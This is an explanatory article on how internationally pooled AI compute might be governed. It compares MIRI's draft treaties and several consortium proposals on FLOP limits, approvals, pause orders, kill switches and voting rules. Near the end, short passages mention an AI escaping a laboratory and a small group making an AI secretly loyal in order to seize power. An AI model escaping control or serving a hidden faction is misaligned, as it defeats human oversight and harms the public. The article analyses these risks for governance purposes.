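# Who approves workloads on internationally pooled AI compute

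## What it means to approve a workload on pooled AI compute

Internationally pooled AI compute is computing power from AI chips whose use depends on a joint decision by several countries. The countries may own the chips together, or private companies may keep them and accept international supervision. A *workload* is a computing job, such as training a model or serving a finished one to the public. The *approval body* is the council, secretariat, panel or team of inspectors that decides which workloads may run. No international body holds this power as of December 2026, though researchers have drafted designs for one and governments have begun to discuss an institution with some related functions.

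Much of the interest in pooled compute comes from the fact that the most capable AI models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas or software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base a draft treaty on this fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people. Other proposals have nearly the opposite aim of helping countries with few chips build their own advanced AI.

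### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts roughly 20 million chips shipped by those five designers by late 2025. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022. One chip at full load draws about as much electricity as a microwave oven, and a frontier AI project uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

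A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A *training run* is a computation that sets or changes those numbers. The definition in Scher and colleagues' draft is deliberately broad and includes the first long pass over a huge dataset, later adjustments for a particular use, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. *Inference* means running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. *Deployment* means making the model available to users, which leads to ongoing inference for as long as people use the product. The same chips can do all of this, as well as research experiments, so a list of who owns which chips doesn't show what the chips are being used for. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates the compute that developers use separately from the compute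 they own.

Every proposal uses two easily confused units, the FLOP and the *H100-equivalent*. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. H100-equivalents measure capacity, meaning how fast a group of chips can work compared with one H100 chip. A small cluster that runs for a long time can perform as many operations as a large one that runs briefly.

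Measuring compute in H100-equivalents requires a convention for comparing chips. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The two conventions give similar ratios for most chips, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI still calls its figure an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. The proxy is much less accurate for inference, where memory and the links between chips matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An approval body that rationed inference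 in H100-equivalents would therefore allocate more capacity than its records showed.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. About 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A pool of most of the world's chips would therefore initially consist mostly of chips in the United States.

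### Three forms of pooling

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies would keep their chips. But nobody could hold a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A *declared facility* is a data centre that its owner has registered with the international body and opened to monitoring. The owner still pays the electricity bill and sells the service, but can no longer run whatever it likes. Other drafts share the approach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty with its own compute threshold.

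A jointly owned project works differently, because the members of the pool are also its main users. Uppsala University (2026) sets out the reasoning for mid-sized economies, which can adopt foreign frontier systems and depend on the states that control them, limit adoption and risk falling behind for good, or pool their compute, energy, talent and data to develop competitive models themselves. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that existing and planned capacity in Europe and other such countries would probably suffice for frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The hard decisions in such a project are whose language, industry or research question gets priority on the machine,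 and how much capacity to reserve for serving the finished model.

The remaining form is a shared public facility that grants time to outsiders. To get nights on a large telescope, astronomers write a proposal, a panel ranks it against the others, and the observatory allocates the available nights. An international AI facility could allocate computing time to universities, small firms and public agencies in the same way.

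All three forms of pool resemble proposals in the wider literature. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) sort proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, including the enforcement of restrictions, joint international research, and the distribution of benefits or access. They also ask whether AI might need a hybrid body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it. So one organisation could run more than one form of pool.

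The form a pool takes matters most to applicants who are refused. A company turned down by a public facility can still rent chips from a commercial cloud. But if every sizeable cluster in the world is in a declared facility, a refusal amounts to a prohibition, because the company has nowhere else to run its workload.

### The decisions inside an approval

"Approval" sounds like a single act. In practice it bundles at least five powers, and a treaty could give each to a different office.

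Approval includes deciding who may apply. Scher and colleagues would let only states that join their agreement carry out supervised AI activities or own the relevant chips, so an applicant elsewhere would be rejected before anyone read the proposal. A less strict approach uses a *national gatekeeper*, a government whose consent or sponsorship an applicant needs before the international body will consider the application.

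The next decision is *permission*, which settles whether the workload may run at all, usually on grounds of safety. The decision might rest on a ceiling on FLOP, a list of approved methods, or an official's judgement. The rules may include a *carve-out*, which exempts a class of workloads, such as medical or self-driving systems, from the general limit. Permission has no inherent quota, so a body could allow every application if it found them all harmless.

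*Allocation* is the decision about how much scarce compute each permitted applicant receives. Allocators have to set quotas because chips that one laboratory is using are not available to another. They consider scientific merit, need, price paid or fair shares between countries, so a perfectly safe project can still come last. Where private owners use their own chips under supervision, allocation may never come up, unless the treaty also caps the total.

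Scher and colleagues would let their technical body order a pause to a running job when monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. Pausing a job has greater consequences than refusing it at the outset, because the applicant has already spent money and, for inference, customers may depend on the service.

Finally, someone has to hear complaints. A procedure for disputes between governments is of limited use to a university whose government will not take up its case.

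### One application and two answers

A university might ask for 500 H100-equivalents for three months to train a protein model, which predicts how proteins fold or bind and so helps researchers look for drugs. This is a modest request by industry standards. The chips would cost about $16 million to buy at the price Scher and colleagues give, and they equal roughly 1/30,000 of Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock.

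Under the definitions above, the job uses 500 H100-equivalents for 90 days. At 989 trillion operations per second each, the chips together perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Running at full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. At half of it, the rate Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, the total is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

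That is nearly double the 10²⁴ FLOP above which their draft would ban training runs. The useful, university-sized project would be illegal unless officials granted it an exemption. They might, since the draft gives medical technology as an example. But someone must first decide that a protein model counts as medicine, and the knowledge that helps to design a drug may also help to design a toxin. If officials refuse, the university gets no compute, even if thousands of chips are idle.

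Now suppose the university gets the carve-out and applies to a public facility that has 3,000 H100-equivalents to allocate and requests for 12,000. The panel likes the proposal well enough but ranks it too low to receive compute. The university now has permission but no allocation, so the model again goes untrained. The two refusals look the same to the university, but they call for quite different remedies. To get permission, it needed evidence about safety. To get an allocation, it needs a stronger proposal or a successful challenge to how the panel ranks proposals.

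The two decisions can also interfere with each other. If the panel cuts the award to 250 H100-equivalents for the same three months, the run at half speed comes to about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ban's threshold, so it would still need approval but no longer an exemption. If the panel instead offers 250 for six months, which an administrator might well regard as the same favour, the total rises back to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the ban applies again. A university that spent its three months on forty separate experiments might keep each one far below the limit, provided the rules did not add them together. Scher and colleagues close part of that gap by counting large-scale searches over training settings as training runs. An office that only allocates chips can thus change what is lawful without meaning to, and an office that wants to favour a firm or a country can use whichever of the two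 decisions leaves the thinner record.

### Existing institutions and indirect evidence

The existing institutions hold discussions and assess evidence. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review their mandates comes in 2027 or 2028. The agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026, refers to promoting cooperation and governance, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a dialogue, according to *U.S.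 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding falls well short of giving countries a joint say over any data centre.

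The closest thing to a mandate for approving workloads is a request to UN members from the President of the Republic of Finland, in an initiative he led with Norway's prime minister. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks them to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain thresholds of capability. These functions do not include approving workloads. Even this limited proposal has critics. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) prefers to build up testing institutes in many countries and connect them through common standards, as happened with the internet. His argument is persuasive for evaluation, which many institutes can do at once, but it applies less easily to chips because the institutes cannot all use the same ones at once. Still,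 one of his own examples, the regional registries that manage internet addresses, shows that several bodies can allocate a scarce resource.

There is no approval body to observe, so all the evidence on how one would behave is indirect, and each kind supports a different sort of claim. Draft designs show which powers the drafters thought necessary and whether the clauses fit together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many of their numbers are guesses, that the political will is missing, and that precedents show such provisions are feasible but not that they would work. Formal models of voting and allocation can prove what a rule implies, but only for members who behave as the model assumes. Experiments on expert review can measure how often two panels would pick the same proposals, but only in the field studied. The records of working compute programmes show who applied and who got time,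 but seldom what rejected applicants would have done with it. Case histories from export control, sanctions and international organisations show that a given abuse or safeguard has occurred under real political pressure, but not how often it would recur with AI chips. Maas and Villalobos caution that proposals that borrow from bodies founded decades ago often underestimate how far states have since moved from creating new institutions towards extending existing ones.

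## Draft treaties that say who may approve a training run

Two draft treaties are detailed enough that a reader can follow an application from start to finish. Both come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. MIRI released the later one, an agreement by Scher and colleagues, on 18 November 2025. The two drafts share many paragraphs and have the same numerical limits, but they give different people the decision on whether to approve a training run.

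### The shared limits

Both drafts sort training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Size of the training run | Rule in both drafts |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before the start, then review and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless a carve-out applies |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

Sixteen H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the lowest threshold by accident. The last row covers models that exist before the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed, and developers had put the parameters of many online for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those copies, but the drafters thought it feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily, so they set a lower ceiling for further training.

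A training run of 10²³ FLOP is ten times the reporting threshold and a tenth of the size that triggers the ban. The university with 500 H100-equivalents could finish it in under five days at half the rated speed. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so this one would cost about $100,000.

Reviewers would first have to decide whether the university is training a new model or adapting one from before the treaty. With approval, a new model could go on to use ten times as much compute. An older model would already be at its limit, so any further training would be illegal.

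### The run under the September draft

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, staffed by diplomats and technical experts from the member countries. The university must apply through its government, which reports the run before it starts and supplies all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP. The government must also give agency staff supervised access to the training data, with logs of who looked at what and protections against copying. The agency may deny the run solely because its staff didn't get enough access. It may also ask for any other document about the run, and it approves in advance a set of small changes that the university may make during training.

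If the agency hasn't responded after 30 days, the application is approved automatically. That is a long wait for a five-day job, but it gives the university a date to plan around. However, the agency can extend the period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time, so an agency that would rather not refuse openly could keep an application waiting for a long time. If the delay becomes excessive, the university's government may appeal to the agency's director or its council.

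The article on training also leaves unclear how far the agency's power to refuse goes. Poor access to data is the only specific ground it gives for denial. The rule about silence implies that every run in this range needs approval, but the commentary printed beside the article in If Anyone Builds It describes the arrangement as "reporting but not approval". The university would then mostly have a duty to inform the agency, which could still pause the run later, whereas an approval requirement would let the agency turn down a run that it dislikes. Negotiators would have to choose between a register of runs and a licensing system.

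Once training starts, the agency may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It may also ask for the finished model and test it.

### The same run under the November draft

The November draft keeps the report, the access to data and the checkpoints, but drops the 30-day rule. The university's government now reports to a Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the data centre, and both sides must approve the run in writing before it begins. Either side may withhold approval or require changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.

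Under these terms, an unanswered application counts as a refusal. The inspectors have no deadline and no duty to give reasons. The university has to wait if the Chinese inspectors are late or if the US and China are in an unrelated dispute.

The commentary on the September draft warned that governments might not trust an international agency to stay independent of its most powerful members, and it mentioned a narrower arrangement between the United States and China as an alternative. Scher and colleagues later took up that alternative because they consider those two countries essential to any agreement, and because a treaty with fewer decision-makers is easier to change. In their draft, the two governments hold the initial council seats and can veto the technical body's decisions.

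This arrangement treats applicants unequally. An American laboratory needs the consent of one foreign government, China's, while a Brazilian laboratory needs the consent of two, and Brazil has no say over American or Chinese runs. The September draft also makes every applicant go through its own government, but the same agency then decides all applications.

The penalty for starting a training run without the required signatures could be severe. Both drafts presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and they permit sabotage and military action as a last resort to stop that. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, and a military strike on a university over a missing signature is unlikely. But the applicant would still have to prove that it was not trying to build superintelligence.

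### Whitelists, carve-outs and pause orders

The AI Technique Whitelist is the November draft's list of approved training methods. Training methods include model architectures, algorithms that adjust the parameters, and ways of selecting data. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list, and the technical body decides what is on it, subject to the two vetoes. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, developers could probably keep using algorithms from before the agreement, and inspectors would probably flag anything newer as a sign of forbidden research.

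A whitelist makes the inspectors' job much easier, because they only have to recognise the methods in a model's code, not predict what the model will be able to do. But it also holds up harmless new methods, and whoever edits the list effectively decides many requests for approval before anyone submits them. Elsewhere in the agreement, Scher and colleagues permit and encourage research on specific applications such as drug discovery. Yet if the university invents a new architecture for its protein model, it may lawfully study the idea but may not train the model at 10²³ FLOP until the technical body adds the architecture to the list.

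Both drafts allow carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical staff considers safe. A carve-out can permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption that smaller runs will be approved. In the September draft, each carve-out also needs a two-thirds vote of the agency's council. In the November draft, the technical body may grant one unless the United States or China objects.

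For the run of 10²³ FLOP, the useful part would be the presumption of approval. But in the November draft, the presumption covers approval by the technical body, and the article has no matching clause for the inspectors. Read literally, the article would still require a medical project with a carve-out to get both signatures and, apparently, to use whitelisted methods. The drafters may not have intended either result.

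In both drafts, "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" can trigger an order to pause a training run that has already begun. The run stays stopped until the technical staff judge it safe to continue. Neither draft defines "worrisome" or limits how long a pause can last. An order can also cover a whole class of runs, so a bad result in one laboratory could halt work in many others. That is reasonable if the danger comes from a method they all use, but it could also be used to stop a competitor quickly, because the staff need only describe the class in terms that fit the competitor's work. Under the November draft, the United States and China could each use their veto to overrule a pause on their own country's runs.

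### A FLOP limit as a rule for reviewers

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Training FLOP can stand in for capability because developers can estimate it in advance and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But the same number of FLOP produces more capability as methods improve, while the explosive force of a kiloton is fixed.

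MIRI concedes several other weaknesses. A model trained on good data can outperform a larger one trained on poor data. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer when it answers, and researchers understand the effect of that extra compute less well. The articles on training have no explicit rule for adding consecutive runs together, so a developer might split the run of 10²³ FLOP into a dozen, each just under 10²² FLOP and each continuing from the last checkpoint.

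Choosing the compute limits is harder still. Scaling laws are empirical relationships between the compute used to train a model and its average error in predicting text. They don't show how low that error must be before a model could, for example, automate AI research, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore describes its limits as a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10²² FLOP isn't enough even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards.

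The limits also age. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years, and it comes within the 10²⁴ limit once *r*ᵗ reaches 100. The waiting time is

*t* = log 100 / log *r*.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 study's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so a hundredfold fall would take about 4.2 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, which shortens that to about 2.6 years. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would bring almost two years of progress at the threefold rate with little warning.

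The reporting limit becomes outdated at the same rate. It is a hundredth of the next limit, so after the same 4.2 or 2.6 years a developer could get today's 10²⁴ FLOP result from a run that nobody reviews. In principle, officials could keep lowering both limits. But after three years of threefold progress a year, the reporting limit would have to fall from 10²² to about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in under five days, so the rule would cover hobbyists it was meant to exempt.

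Both drafts let the head of the technical staff change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the November draft, a single veto is enough to make it lapse, so an emergency cut that hurts American or Chinese developers might not last long.

Scher and colleagues would keep the limits from going out of date mainly by restricting research that improves algorithms. This can't prevent progress before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI expected to happen one or two years after November 2025. One year has now passed. By the two estimates of progress, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today achieves what took 3 × 10²⁴ or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP then. That range includes the size of DeepSeek-R1's training run. MIRI had set the limit slightly below models of that kind, but a run within the limit may now be enough to match their capability.

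Scher and colleagues still rely on FLOP because, they say, recent advances in AI have come mainly from more computing power. The more progress comes from better algorithms and data instead, the less a reviewer can tell from the size of a run. MIRI wrote in November 2025 that newer evidence already pointed to a trend much faster than threefold a year.

### Are the limits too low?

One of the two main complaints critics have made in online discussions of the November draft is that its limits are far below anything in existing law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Those laws impose duties on developers rather than banning the training, so the gap in strictness is wider than the difference in thresholds.

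The other complaint is that the evidence doesn't justify banning such small training runs. By one public estimate, the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the proposed limit, without causing a catastrophe.

MIRI replies that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. It adds that the best models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, including AI research. People could also keep using existing models, so the world would give up only future improvements. On the comparison with existing law, MIRI said that it had worked mainly from an analysis of safety, while legislators may have been guided by what was politically feasible.

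The strength of this argument depends on whether the ban on research would work. Without a ban, the 500-fold margin would disappear in about 5.7 years at threefold annual progress, or 3.5 years at sixfold, and a low limit is a sensible allowance for that. A fully effective ban would stop algorithmic progress, and a limit 500 times below what the world has already lived through would then be hard to defend for long. MIRI accepts part of this point. It thinks solid predictions might become possible if progress in algorithms and data really had stopped, and the limits can change. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary starting point, which officials would raise once they had evidence the research ban was working. But the November draft makes raising it difficult, because either council member can block the change.

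Some people worry that the limits are too high. They would be far too high if someone could train a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, and no inspector could enforce a limit low enough to prevent that. An approval scheme for large runs therefore makes sense only if dangerous runs require a lot of compute.

### Schemes from 2026

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presented a much shorter, informal version of the November draft in May, and the paper by Scher and colleagues was formally published in July. The July abstract still describes the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today", with a warning that advances in AI could weaken it. The condition "today" is important because the limits become outdated quickly.

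The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly took a different approach on the website Just Security in November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, which would give them a reason to limit themselves even without a powerful international agency. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, aims to constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit.

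Unlike an approver, an auditor could confirm that the university's run stayed at 10²³ FLOP and used the declared methods without having the power to stop it from starting. The university would avoid the month's wait or the two signatures. But an audit may come too late if the danger lies in the model's existence rather than in how people use it. An audit scheme also still needs someone to write the rules that auditors apply and decide what happens when a developer breaks them.

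Scher and colleagues leave room for a similar start. On their gradual path to a full agreement, the United States and China would first notify each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Joint limits and tests of verification would come later. During the notification stage, each government would still decide which of its own country's runs to allow, but would know more about what the other had allowed.

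## Proposals for multinational AI consortia and their rules for using compute

Under MIRI's drafts, an international body would supervise other people's training runs, while a consortium would do the training itself on chips its members bought together or reserved for it. Someone would still have to decide whether outside companies may start large runs, and someone would also have to choose what to run next on the shared chips.

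The earliest detailed plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposes making one secure laboratory the only place in the world that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most kinds of work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) favours a partnership between the US government, its allies and the large Western AI companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for mid-sized economies. The most specific rules are in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international body that built the first global satellite network.

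| Proposal | Who may train frontier models | Who chooses the projects | What outsiders receive | What private firms may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium alone | Unspecified | Limits on chip imports until they join | Train models below the limit |
| Belfield | In practice, mainly the partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | Nothing definite | Join as partners, or use older chips |
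| Abecassis and colleagues | Anyone | Appointed managers, under member states | Possibly a role as research partners | Compete, or build on the shared model |
| Forethought | The project, and others with its approval | Members, voting by investment | Restricted access and a share of profits | Work under contract, or train below the limit |

### Who may train

To enforce MAGIC's monopoly, governments that signed the treaty would order cloud providers on their territory to block training runs above a limit, and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure MIRI later chose for its proposed ban. But MAGIC would begin its own experiments with the largest models of 2023, such as GPT-4. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit for everyone else.

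Hausenloy and colleagues expect narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, to continue as before, but the FLOP limit would also block some of them because it applies whatever a model is for. The university's protein model from the earlier example would exceed the limit, so cloud providers would have to block it, and the university could not apply for an exemption. MAGIC plans to start with narrow scientific tasks, so the university's best hope would be that the consortium chose to train a similar model itself.

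Belfield's proposal would have nearly the same effect without a ban. The partnership would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, train a pilot model on them and, if that went well, repeat this every one to two years. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first and perhaps, for a set period, to nobody else. After training a model, the partnership could pass the chips on to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. Private laboratories could keep operating under their own governments' safety rules, but always on older hardware.

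Access to chips is the main reason to join a consortium. Belfield estimates that a frontier run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, which is comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of the entire world stock. Few companies or countries could assemble that many alone.

The Forethought note contains two different rules. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project, which would give the project a monopoly. The draft treaty in the appendix is milder and lets a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves the run and can verify that the model isn't gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. Under this rule, the project would license its own competitors' training runs. The treaty's limit is a thousand times MAGIC's. It is also twice the size of the largest runs in the public estimate that MIRI's critics cited, so at first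 it might not constrain anyone.

Abecassis and colleagues do not ask for exclusive rights. Their partnership would compete with American and Chinese developers, using machines such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 AI chips, and five planned European sites with at least 100,000 each. They assume that American companies would keep selling them advanced chips, so the US government could stop the project by refusing export licences.

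### Who decides what the machine runs

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan is essential too, but it could join only as an ordinary member because, according to the note, this would make China more likely to take part. The note concedes that such a small group is unfair to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any international control.

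The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise. Members would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold a narrow majority. The Forethought draft lists the major decisions that would need a supermajority, including which company gets the contract and when to deploy a model. The list doesn't include approving an outsider's training run, so on a literal reading of the treaty, that would be an ordinary decision, which the United States could take alone.

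Physical controls would offset some of that power. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so that at least six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. The kill switches and encryption would guard against the United States seizing the data centres once they have produced AGI.

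The note leaves unclear whether one founder could use the kill switch on its own. If so, New Zealand could in effect veto any workload, however routine. The author doubts that Washington would accept the switches at all, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

In Belfield's proposed partnership, the United States would openly be in control. He considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes that partly reflect contributions, but expects none of them to be adopted, because each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Washington would probably make decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. But the clusters would be on American soil, under American security agencies, so a country that left could not take them with it. Its remaining leverage would be over the chips, equipment and talent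 needed for future clusters.

Belfield's paper also proposes a stronger safeguard, chips that would not start a frontier training run until every party had approved the workload with a cryptographic signature. This would give each party a veto, but Belfield proposes it as a way to make stolen or diverted chips useless and doesn't include it in his account of how the partnership would make decisions.

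MAGIC has no council or voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that combines the consortium with a global cap on compute, would let innovation proceed once world leaders and AI experts determined it was safe and beneficial. That condition doesn't settle what happens if the leaders and experts disagree. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed managers to run their partnership under the oversight of member states, because long searches for consensus have slowed earlier international projects. They leave the details to the founders.

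### What members and outsiders receive

The consortia would share finished models or research results much more often than chips. MAGIC's first products would be scientific findings, which it could copy to every member at almost no cost after checking that they were safe. Very few people would work inside MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues propose selecting researchers for expertise, security and the absence of conflicts of interest, with international balance where possible. A small country might therefore give up training advanced AI at home without ever having one of its scientists admitted.

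Belfield describes two ways to share a trained model. The partnership could run it centrally and let people in member countries use it over the internet, or it could send copies to licensed companies and public agencies, which would adapt the model and sell access in their own countries. He compares the second method to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to monitor the licensees to make sure they didn't copy the model or train it further in ways that gave it dangerous abilities.

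Abecassis and colleagues distinguish between the two main uses of compute, training and inference. Training is a large fixed cost that doesn't depend on a country's population, so it makes sense to share it. The cost of inference grows with the number of users, and members could handle it separately. Each member might contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive access and licensing rights in proportion. Domestic companies could then adapt the shared model for particular industries without paying for the basic training. With proportional access, however, the members with the least compute of their own would probably also receive the least from the pool.

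Countries outside the Forethought project could qualify as "in good standing" by not attacking members and not running large training jobs without permission. They would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that didn't qualify would lose AI-related trade. The draft treaty lists the ability to buy frontier chips (the H100 or better) as a benefit for members only, so a university in a country that was only in good standing might be unable to buy the chips for the protein run, even though the run would be about 1/500 of the approval limit.

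### The argument over a single project

The main argument for exclusive rights is that a sole developer would have more time for safety work. Companies close to AGI have a reason to skimp on it, because a rival may get there first. A sole developer could stop for a few months to study a worrying result. According to the Forethought note, more control over when to stop and start would be worth having even if it meant AGI arrived earlier.

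Supporters also expect partners to restrain the leading country. Belfield argues that a government would struggle to secretly plan a surprise attack using advanced AI if it first had to persuade its allies and several companies. The partnership could also show rivals edited versions of its risk assessments to reassure them without revealing its methods.

How much racing would stop depends on who joins. MAGIC would be open to all countries, so it could in principle end the contest between the United States and China. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and his partnership would keep the best chips from China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that China might respond to a merger of Western projects by centralising its own, or by trying harder to steal the Western models. Washington might also find it harder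 to pause a project it had created to beat China. The alliance that looks easiest to form would therefore do the least to reduce US-Chinese rivalry. The blueprint for mid-sized economies would add another competitor, though Abecassis and colleagues hope that competition for researchers would encourage responsible practice elsewhere.

Some critics oppose any exemption from a compute cap for a consortium. They argue that a cap makes sense because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that an AI that escapes from an international laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. If runs just above the cap are safe, they say, countries will want to do them for their own purposes, and if the runs might be dangerous, the consortium shouldn't do them either. They also think people would accept a rule with no exceptions more readily than one that trusts a supposedly more responsible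 group.

MAGIC's plan partly answers the critics' dilemma, because the consortium would first reproduce existing capabilities in forms it could prove safe, then extend them slowly, and stop if it couldn't prove the next step safe. The dilemma is also too simple. Officials would set a cap low to allow for what they don't know, so some runs above it would probably be harmless if done carefully.

But that reply becomes less convincing as models become more capable, and it relies on proofs that nobody yet knows how to produce. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs. They also warn that if the consortium found ways to get the same ability from smaller models, other developers could use those methods to make the largest models much more capable. A leak of those methods could therefore make AI outside the consortium more dangerous, even if the consortium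 never lost control of its own models.

Another objection to a single Western project applies even if the AI works exactly as its owners intend. According to the 2024 Forethought essay, such a project would have no rival with both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models to the rest of the world, and it would probably work very closely with the US government. A small group might find it easier to make the AI secretly loyal to them and, in the worst case, to take power permanently. The project could adopt internal checks and let many companies resell its models, but its leaders could later reverse those policies, whereas competing companies have to offer good products to survive. The essay's best guess, given with little confidence, is that centralisation would do more harm than good.

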